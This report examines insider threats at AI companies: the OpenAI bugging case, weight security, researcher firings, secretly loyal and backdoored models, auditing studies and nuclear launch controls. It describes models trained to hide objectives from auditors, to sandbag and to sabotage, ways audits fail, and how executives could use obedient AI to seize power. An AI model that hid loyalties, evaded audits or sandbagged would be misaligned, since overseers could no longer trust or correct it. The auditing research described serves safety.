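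Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since alleged that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and that the engineer discussed Saudi AI projects with a member of the royal family. If this is right, OpenAI caught the last recording within days but missed many earlier ones.

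The defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that the former OpenAI engineer was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation isn't complete (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026)). On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The next day, prosecutors asked a court to revoke his release, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026)).

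OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is somewhat reassuring, and OpenAI deserves credit for finding the device and calling the FBI. But outsiders are again relying on the company's search of its own records.

### How much security the weights need

The usual standard for guarding weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer, including bribing or coercing its staff, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

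| Security level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million, with ten people working for several months |
| 4 | Leading states on routine operations | Up to $10 million, with 100 people working for a year |
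| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion, with 1,000 people working for years |

A disgruntled employee belongs at level 3. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against, because that employee has the service's money and expertise as well as inside access. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

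Developers have been fairly frank that they can't promise to stop every insider. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. Under its policy, these protections were aimed at most non-state attackers but not at sophisticated insiders, meaning roughly those who already had, or could request, lasting access to systems that handle the weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, recommended RAND-style security levels based on how dangerous a model's abilities were, up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Outsiders can learn from this what protection Google thinks such a model needs, but not what protection its models actually have.

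The levels also measure protection against theft, but someone can change what Grok tells people about South Africa without stealing the model. A company could reach level 5 and still let one employee edit the prompt of a chatbot that millions of people use.

### The usual defences and where they stop

Companies can give each employee access only to what their current job requires. This is probably the most useful defence, since people can't misuse what they can't reach. But some employees need access to the models to train, run and repair them, and permissions tend to outlast the jobs they were for. Jasmine Wang, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, had received access to an executive's email for recruiting. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and that it failed to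 do so.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before a dangerous step goes ahead. It works well against a lone thief if the second person checks what they are approving, but people who approve dozens of routine requests a day soon stop reading them closely. The rule also covers only the steps the company thought to include, and companies usually keep a faster route for emergencies. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompts.

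Tamper-evident logs record who did what and make later edits visible. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry invalidates every fingerprint after it. The log doesn't prevent any action, and it helps only if somebody reads it. Whoever controls the whole log could also rebuild it from the beginning undetected, unless the company regularly deposits a fingerprint with somebody outside. Without that deposit, the log may protect executives from their engineers, but it gives the public very little protection.

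Vetting means checking people before they get access, and perhaps again later. Nuclear-weapon states screen the people who handle their weapons much more intrusively than a software company could. But even good vetting only describes a person's past, and people can later run into debt, grow angry with their employer, or face threats. A background check would not have helped in Belfast in 2004, when robbers took the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage and made the officials help them empty the vault.

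### Why organisations overrate their own people

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) collects failures of this kind from armies, laboratories, banks and nuclear sites. Their first lesson is that organisations shouldn't assume serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. Managers like and trust the people they work with and are slow to reconsider when something looks wrong.

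Warning signs often don't lead to action, because several people each notice a little and nobody combines what they saw. Bunn and Sagan cite Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues and supervisors had seen alarming behaviour, but his written evaluations stayed positive. Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that insiders act alone, that staff follow the security rules, or that only malicious insiders do damage.

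AI developers may be especially prone to trusting their staff too much. Many of their employees joined because they believe in the company's mission, and research goes faster when colleagues share ideas freely. Suspicion would therefore do these companies more harm than it would do a bank. This is a reason to expect weak defences against insiders, but not evidence that AI researchers are less honest than bankers.

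Hiring more people to guard the models doesn't necessarily make them safer. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. Each new guard is another person who could steal from the site. Guards may also relax because they expect somebody else to be watching, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

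To illustrate how quickly the first of these effects grows, suppose that one employee in 1,000 would misuse access to the weights, and that each employee's chance of doing so is independent of the others'.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would misuse it | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 500 | 39% | 9% |

Under a two-person rule, the relevant column is the one for two people, assuming that the two could find each other and that no one could be tricked into helping. Cutting the list from 500 people to 50 reduces the chance in that column about 76-fold. Limiting access and requiring joint approval therefore work much better together than either does alone. However, these figures overstate the benefit of both measures because they treat each employee's risk as independent, and a foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee may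 well try for a second.

Sagan's argument doesn't mean that companies should have fewer safeguards. An extra reviewer who can refuse a change but can't make one adds little danger, though giving that reviewer a full copy of the model adds a good deal more.

### Secrecy rules and people who warn

All of these defences can also work against an employee who has noticed something wrong. Narrow access keeps that employee from seeing the evidence, logs show whom the employee talked to, and confidentiality rules can let the company dismiss the employee for telling an outsider. Relaxing the defences makes theft easier, but tightening them may deprive the public of its best source of information about what happens inside the company.

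In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned the board that the company was poorly protected against foreign theft. OpenAI accused him of leaking and denied that his warning had led to the dismissal. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material. Weeks after the firing, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

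Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

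OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a later statement, it called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

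Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues argue that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

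Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew he was doing this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By the letter's account, the emails arrived mixed in with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny giving The Information the story it published in September about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

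OpenAI has a reasonable case. A company that holds dangerous models must be able to dismiss people who break its information rules, including safety researchers, who see some of its most sensitive material. It may also have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details about former employees. OpenAI staff found the recording device on about 30 September, one day before the dismissals became public. Neither side connects the two events in its statements, but OpenAI clearly had reason to worry about leaks. The three researchers also have an obvious interest in how people judge their conduct.

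Still, OpenAI could have issued the same statement whether it had caught three careless employees or wanted to get rid of three inconvenient ones. It could at least have told the researchers its reasons in writing. According to the letter, rumours about a shared board-level memo were circulating, and nobody had ever raised the matter with the researchers.

Whoever is right, employees who can't tell which act led to the dismissals will probably avoid anything that resembles it, including legitimate conversations with outside evaluators. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI rejects that reading, but its employees can't check it without specifics. Twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

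The conflict between preventing theft and allowing whistleblowing is partly avoidable, because thieves and whistleblowers mostly want to take different things. A thief wants weights, code and research secrets. Somebody who thinks the company is hiding a danger usually needs to pass on a test result, an ignored warning or the date managers learned of a problem. A company can lock down the weights completely without forbidding employees to disclose this kind of information.

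Explaining how an agent escaped a test environment may require details that would help a competitor or an attacker, so staff need someone outside the company who can receive them in confidence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protected certain safety employees who reported serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. METR, a private evaluator, is none of these. What an employee may tell METR therefore depends on the developer's own rules, which Korbak and colleagues say were changing while they worked. Their letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which OpenAI could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

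## What if the company's own leaders are the danger?

Every defence against a dishonest employee needs somebody senior to enforce it. A chief executive can usually change who has access, choose who approves whose requests, and replace the staff who read the logs. The control guarantee doesn't protect against the company's leaders, because they decide what the company directs its AI to do.

### The obedience argument

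The worry about leaders rests on three premises:

1. An AI that obeys its controller completely will carry out harmful orders as reliably as harmless ones.
2. Outsiders' safety then depends on which orders the controller gives, and on whether anybody else can stop the harmful ones.
3. Until now, the people best placed to stop a harmful order have often been those who had to carry it out, and an obedient AI can replace them.

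It follows that the more completely an AI obeys its controller, the more outsiders' safety depends on that controller. The first premise is true almost by definition. The second allows that boards, courts, rival companies and voters can sometimes stop a leader without the AI's help. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

The argument doesn't show that obedience is bad for outsiders. A rough formula helps to show when it would be:

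> chance of serious harm = (1 − o) × m + o × c

Here o is the chance that the AI obeys, m is the chance of serious harm if it doesn't, and c is the chance of serious harm if it does, because the controller orders something harmful and nobody prevents it. With imaginary values of 90% for o, 20% for m and 2% for c, the total chance of serious harm is 3.8%, and a little under half of that comes from the controller. Perfect obedience would cut the total to 2%, all of it from the controller. Outsiders would be safer, but they would depend entirely on whoever gave the orders.

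Now suppose the obedient AI also replaced the staff who would have refused a harmful order, raising c to 6%. Outsiders would then be worse off than with the less obedient AI.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers' dependence on other people naturally spreads power through society, and that AI able to do those people's work could end that dependence.

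In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but within hours lawmakers got inside and voted to lift it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had been slow to carry out their orders.

Refusing an order can alert the public even when it doesn't stop the order. In 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, but by the end of the evening the public knew that something was badly wrong. An AI that simply obeyed would not have alerted the public in this way.

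Staff can restrain a company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. Google needed its engineers, who could easily have found other jobs. A company whose AI did most of the engineering would have less reason to listen to its staff.

The need for other people's cooperation has never been a dependable safeguard. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. But coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution. A commander with an army of obedient machines wouldn't have to worry about that loyalty.

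### How AI could concentrate power

In an April 2025 report, Forethought identifies three developments that would help a small group seize power: AI workforces loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. It considers company executives, heads of state and military officials most likely to try. All three developments depend on AI much more advanced than the systems that existed at the time.

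A company could acquire a loyal AI workforce without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. The AI will then do anything legal that the company's leaders ask, which may include giving the next model a hidden loyalty.

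Forethought expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law and ordinary ethical rules, especially in government and the armed forces, so it doesn't expect them to be slavishly loyal by default. But leaders have their own reasons to want obedient AI, and a war or other crisis could rush the decision about how obedient to make it. Leaders also have legitimate authority, so telling AI to ignore them wouldn't solve the problem.

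A little experimental evidence suggests that some models already favour the boss. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) compared how eight models made investment decisions when they reported to a chief executive and when they reported to an auditor. Five of the eight, each from a different laboratory, shifted significantly when the chief executive had something at stake. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not shift in that direction, and o4-mini showed no significant effect. These three models are now old, and making budget decisions is very different from assisting a coup. Still, the variation suggests that deference to a leader isn't inevitable.

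A secret loyalty can set a goal and leave the model to work out how to pursue it, unlike a backdoor, which is a specific hidden behaviour that a trigger such as a code word switches on.

Forethought thinks executives are the most likely to benefit from an AI model with a secret loyalty, because they have the most power over how a company trains its models. In 2025 it judged that giving a prominent model such a loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult, since it would take a lot of skilled work. If AI does that work, far fewer people are in a position to notice. A model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to the models it helps to build.

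Nobody has shown that a company has secretly made its AI loyal to its leaders. The nearest public case came in July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. That explanation is plausible, and the behaviour was easy to spot, but a model can evidently end up consulting its owner's opinions without notice to users.

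A company's leaders could misuse a model without tampering with it if they had exclusive access. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they will probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for longer. They may also restrict their own staff. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, arguing that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risk. The executive would then have help with strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match, and could use it to hide an AI's secret loyalty from auditors.

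A scenario by Kastner, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), sets out what would have to go wrong. It makes four assumptions:

- Developers have learned to give AI the goals they intend.
- Checking which goals an AI has remains harder, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country are far ahead of the rest.
- The chief executive is hungry for power and takes the chance when it comes.

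The scenario points out a tension between the first two, because a developer that can't check an AI's goals will struggle to know whether it has instilled the right ones. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself doesn't take over first. The group calls these figures guesses, and the tenfold range shows how little evidence anyone has.

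### Looking for a secret loyalty

Researchers test their detection methods by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known such test in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught a version of Claude about 52 invented biases in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. One was a bias toward recipes with chocolate in them. The model learned to seek high scores by exploiting these biases, and the researchers then trained it to conceal this when questioned.

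Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer can, and failed despite extensive efforts. One team's failure doesn't prove much, but later experiments mostly support the conclusion that questioning alone often isn't enough.

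One successful method made the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had learned to hide the secret when writing as the assistant, but sometimes revealed it when writing as the user. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with an openly available model and found that this method almost never worked after they trained the model to resist questioning.

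Because human audits are slow, much of the later work uses AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how such agents did on the original test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties, and gave an agent ten guesses per model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones.

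| Test | Weaker search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents on the 2025 test | One agent found the objective 13% of the time | Many agents with pooled findings found it 42% of the time |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models | An agent with ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time | The same agent with the best extra tool succeeded 58.0% of the time |
| Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalties | Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found 0% | Auditors who knew the name got between 0% and 17%, depending on the model and method |
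| Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs | An AI auditor alone exposed one of three | A person working with the AI auditor caught all three and cleared both harmless models |

The saboteurs were easy targets because nobody had trained them to hide. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger agent might do better. On the other hand, it could assume that every model had something to find, which an auditor of a real product can't. Lamerton and Roger had much more success checking the training data than questioning the model. Outsiders can check that data only if the developer shares it.

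Two newer methods look for evidence beyond what a model openly states. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses a base model, which predicts text but hasn't been trained as an assistant, to estimate which hidden instruction best explains a set of answers. Given 30 answers, the method scored 0.94 at distinguishing a model with a secret wish to do harm from an ordinary one, while the best conventional classifier scored 0.48. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But when the models produced sequences of numbers instead of text, the method could not distinguish a secret wish to do harm from a secret wish for friendship.

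*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a suspect model with the public model it was built from and translates the difference into a ranked list of words. If somebody had trained the suspect model to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The method requires the weights of both models, so outsiders can't use it to check the models of a company that keeps its weights private.

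*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a workshop paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, argues that defenders have one advantage because a secret loyalty must serve somebody in particular. Auditors can therefore list the people and states with the means and motive to plant one, and test whether the model treats any of them differently from similar figures. The developer's chief executive would be near the top of the list. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the advantage is still small, because knowing the right name raised detection to only 17% at best.

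There is probably some time to improve these methods. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence or independence to scheme for a hidden master across many situations, though they might soon. They recommend several layers of defence: secure computers, checks on training data, audits of the finished model, and monitoring while it runs. They include monitoring because people may never be certain that a model has no hidden master.

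### What a clean result leaves open

How much a clean audit should reassure people depends on how often the audit would catch a secret loyalty if the model had one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of secret loyalties, the best overall figure in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.2%. If the audit catches 17%, the chance falls only to 4.2%, and if it catches none, the chance stays at 5%.

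Auditors can also clear the wrong model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. After a first phase of 160 person-hours, they were more than 90% confident that each of three harmless models was doing this. They put the probability at 25% for one of the models that really was underperforming deliberately, and described it as "the only model that should be deployed".

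Even a perfect audit would not answer the obedience argument. It would show that one set of weights had no secret loyalty on the day of the audit, but the company could retrain the model a week later. Auditors looking for secret loyalties would also find none in a model that openly does whatever the chief executive orders.

### Reasons to fear leaders less

AI companies compete for customers, staff and government contracts, which limits what any one leader can do. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when there is only one leading project. Close rivals could build systems to monitor each other's AI, and governments could buy from several companies. Competition also makes the slanted election chatbot easier to detect, because a journalist can ask a rival's chatbot the same question and compare the answers.

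The protection that rival developers offer depends on the race staying close. Forethought expects fewer competitors as costs rise and AI speeds up the leading companies' research, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Rivals can examine only the models a company has released, while its leaders may be using better ones. Competition also pushes companies to replace staff with AI quickly, which removes people who might have refused a harmful order.

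A different objection is that AI outside anyone's control is the larger danger, and strong developer control is the remedy. In the formula, m would be much larger than c. The public record so far supports that view. The incidents of 2026 involved agents doing things that nobody had ordered, and there is no known case of a chief executive using an obedient AI to seize power. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2% to 20% also covers only futures in which AI doesn't take over first, so the more likely an AI takeover is, the lower the overall risk from chief executives.

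Many safeguards work against both dangers. Monitoring that executives can't switch off would catch an agent acting on its own as well as one acting on a leader's private orders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are the easier danger to defend against. Merging AI projects, however, could reduce one danger while increasing the other. It might ease the race and make theft harder, but it would give more power to whoever ran the merged project.

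Most executives never try to overthrow a government, and none of this research offers evidence that a current AI leader plans to. But outsiders can't check a leader's motives, and one bad leader could be enough. If the leaders of six companies each had an independent 2% chance of abusing their power, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 11%. Forethought also expects that many offenders would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

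Some of the industry's founders took this danger seriously from early on. In an email that emerged in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, warned Musk that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". An ambitious chief executive also has a selfish reason to hesitate before making an AI loyal to himself. The AI Futures Project points out that such an AI would look the same from outside as one that was using him and planned to turn on him later.

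### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, perhaps it should also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law and giving them legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before entrusting agents with government power, people should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

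Making an AI follow human preferences won't make it obey the law if the preferences are those of a chief executive who wants to break it. Some readers of an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, doubted that law-following AI was necessary. One argued that an AI which follows human preferences would already obey any obviously good law, which may be true if it follows the preferences of people in general.

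The law also leaves gaps. Telling a chatbot to play down bad news about a candidate may be legal in many places. Forethought warns that planting a secret loyalty in an AI may also be legal, and wants a separate rule against it. In a dictatorship, a law-following AI would help the censors. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal foundations and whether engineers could make it work.

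Somebody must also decide what the law means when a president and a court disagree. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases and finds a danger in each. An AI that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives those people too much power. An AI that always defers to a committee or court would let that body stage a coup. An AI that relies on its own reading might act on a loophole nobody foresaw. Forethought advises testing models and their rules on as many strange cases as possible before relying on them.

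An even harder problem is that the power to refuse orders could weaken the developer's ability to correct a faulty system. For example, the election chatbot might wrongly learn that some citizens living abroad can't vote. If the developer then adds the correct rule to its instructions, the chatbot might ignore the rule because it treats following it as helping people commit fraud. The more firmly the developer has trained the model to put its own reading of the law first, the harder it is to correct that reading with an instruction.

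Anthropic's constitution for Claude, however, tries to distinguish refusing an order from resisting correction. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It also says Claude should not use deception or sabotage to resist shutdown or retraining. A chatbot that followed both rules might still refuse to give the correct advice, but engineers could retrain it without its agreement.

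That solution works best while people do the retraining. If AI agents do most of a company's engineering, they might refuse to retrain another model because they share its mistake. The company would then need staff who could still do the work without the agents.

Retraining can also weaken the protection that an AI's refusals give. A chief executive whose AI refuses an illegal order can tell the engineers to train the refusal away. The refusal would cause a delay and perhaps create some witnesses, as the refusals of 1973 did, but it wouldn't last long if the chief executive controlled the training. A law-following AI therefore protects outsiders from a company's leader only if the leader needs other people's consent to change it.

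### Limits that bind the chief executive

Forethought wants security measures that work even against a company's most senior insiders. Separate human teams would control different stages of training, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review the code. The company would save a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so people could check whether anybody had changed the weights. It would restrict versions without safeguards, or avoid making them. Auditors and several teams of employees would have AI as capable as the executives' own, so that no leader could plant a loyalty in the AI that was too sophisticated for anyone else to find.

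The AI Futures Project recommends that AI companies start early on being open about what happens inside them, and later add tamper-proof oversight of every employee. It suggests that a company's published rules for model behaviour also apply to its internal models, so that leaders have no private version that will help with anything. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* likewise recommends that developers trust nobody automatically in the training process, including executives.

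These limits would slow a company down, and some could make an emergency worse. A leader who needs three signatures to repair a dangerous model may act too late. Companies could avoid much of this problem by letting one person stop a model but requiring several to retrain it or remove its safeguards. Stopping a model by mistake can do harm, but it rarely helps anyone seize power.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards. A company's internal policy is the easiest to change. A contract with a government is harder to change because neither side can rewrite it alone. A leader who withdraws access from auditors or staff at least alerts them that something has changed. Forethought hopes that leaders will accept such limits now, while none of them knows who would otherwise end up with the power.

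## How do nuclear states prevent an unauthorised launch?

For about 80 years, governments with nuclear weapons have had to entrust them to officers, guards and technicians while making sure that nobody uses them without permission. AI developers are only starting to face this problem. Many of the governments' methods and failures are now public, at least for the United States.

### Always and never

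Political leaders want nuclear weapons to work every time they properly order a launch, even after a surprise attack. They also want the weapons never to go off otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft or an officer's own decision. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called this the always/never problem. American officials call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control, as Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*.

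Nuclear states need to prevent unauthorised launches and ensure that authorised ones can go ahead, and these two demands conflict. A lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one if the code doesn't arrive. Leaving a spare code at every base solves that problem, but gives the rogue officer the code too. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. This can make the conflict worse, because civilian leaders tend to be in a capital city that an enemy can destroy.

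*Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver, 1992) distinguishes two ways of controlling nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, civilian leaders withhold something the military needs to fire the weapons, such as the codes, until they want them used. Under delegative control, officers already have everything they need to fire, and leaders trust them to wait for an order. Delegative control makes it more likely that the weapons can be fired when ordered, but it protects less against an unauthorised launch. States have moved back and forth between the two, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) adds that some may change their arrangements during a crisis.

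Assertive control doesn't require a coded lock. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, found no evidence that China had such locks, but China kept its warheads off its missiles, so a crew would have needed two hours to prepare a launch. An AI company that lets one on-call engineer change a live model alone has chosen delegative control, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

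### Checking that the order is real

To order a launch, an American president first proves their identity to a military command centre, using a code from a card the president carries. The centre then sends the crews a short coded instruction called an emergency action message. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers each compare the codes in the message with sealed codes from a locked safe, and they proceed only if the codes match.

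Authentication stops an enemy, or an officer without the codes, from forging an order, but it doesn't stop anyone who can send a message that authenticates. Feaver and Geers point out that if a president gives a commander advance permission to fire in an emergency, that commander will also be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone lower in the chain of command. The crew also can't tell from the codes whether a president's order is wise or lawful.

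### Two officers in each of two centres

The two-person rule prevents one officer from launching alone, whether or not a genuine order has arrived. In the launch centres for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, the launch switches are too far apart for one person to turn them together. A launch also normally requires a second centre. As Abrams described the system in 1991, four officers in two separate centres each had to decide to launch, and any other centre in the squadron could send a command to inhibit it.

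The two-person rule stops a lone officer who has a breakdown, takes a bribe or wants to start a war. It doesn't stop a group acting together, and it assumes that both members of a crew are awake. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, writes that crews had slept on duty all along and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. While one officer slept, the other was effectively alone with the controls.

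Most nuclear states apply some version of the two-person rule to the people who handle the weapons, but several leave the decision to launch to one leader (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019).

### Locks that need a code from somewhere else

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. Slides by the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) list whom the locks should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. Allies were the first concern. Around 1960 the United States had placed many of its weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and members of Congress who inspected the arrangements were alarmed at how little prevented an ally from using an American bomb. President Kennedy halted the spread of weapons to allied forces, and in June 1962 he ordered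 locks for those already with NATO forces.

Some early locks took a four-digit code, so a patient thief could have tried all 10,000 combinations. Later versions used longer codes and shut down after too many wrong guesses. The lock is built into the weapon, inside a barrier designed to resist tampering. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that getting round it should be extremely difficult.

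The military didn't welcome the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that one device couldn't make the weapons both safer and quicker to use, and they considered those in Europe safe enough already. Partly to placate the armed forces, the engineers chose a less restrictive name for the device, which according to Bellovin began as the "Prohibited Action Link". The Joint Chiefs had a point, because a locked weapon is useless if an attack kills whoever holds the code or cuts the radio link. Feaver and Geers observe that advance permission to fire also doesn't help a commander who can't open the lock.

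A coded lock stops someone who seizes a weapon from using it, unless they also have the code. It doesn't stop people who were properly given the code, and for decades some weapons had no lock. Abrams reported in 1991 that the US Navy had none on its submarine missiles, so a captain and several officers could physically have launched them without permission from above. In 1994, a Pentagon review called for coded controls on the submarines by 1997.

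### The code of eight zeros

Minuteman crews had to unlock their missiles electronically before firing them. In 2004 Blair wrote that the unlock code was eight zeros until 1977, and that every crew knew it. When Congress asked, the Pentagon replied that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

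Blair responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the eight code wheels should be at zero under normal conditions. Its launch checklist had the crew turn the unlocking switch without first entering any other code. A step for entering one did not appear until the March 1978 edition.

Blair also quotes a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The command wanted to make official the practice of letting one crew member sleep on duty. To compensate for relaxing the two-person rule, it removed the unlocking code from the launch centres and arranged for it to arrive with the launch order.

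Bellovin disputes part of this in *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004). He points out that a permissive action link is part of the warhead, whereas the Minuteman panel controlled the missile. He adds that the Pentagon introduced the links because it feared losing weapons to somebody else, not because it distrusted its own launch officers. He seems to be right about the terminology. But the all-zero code didn't particularly surprise him, given how much the Pentagon worried that a lock might block a genuine launch.

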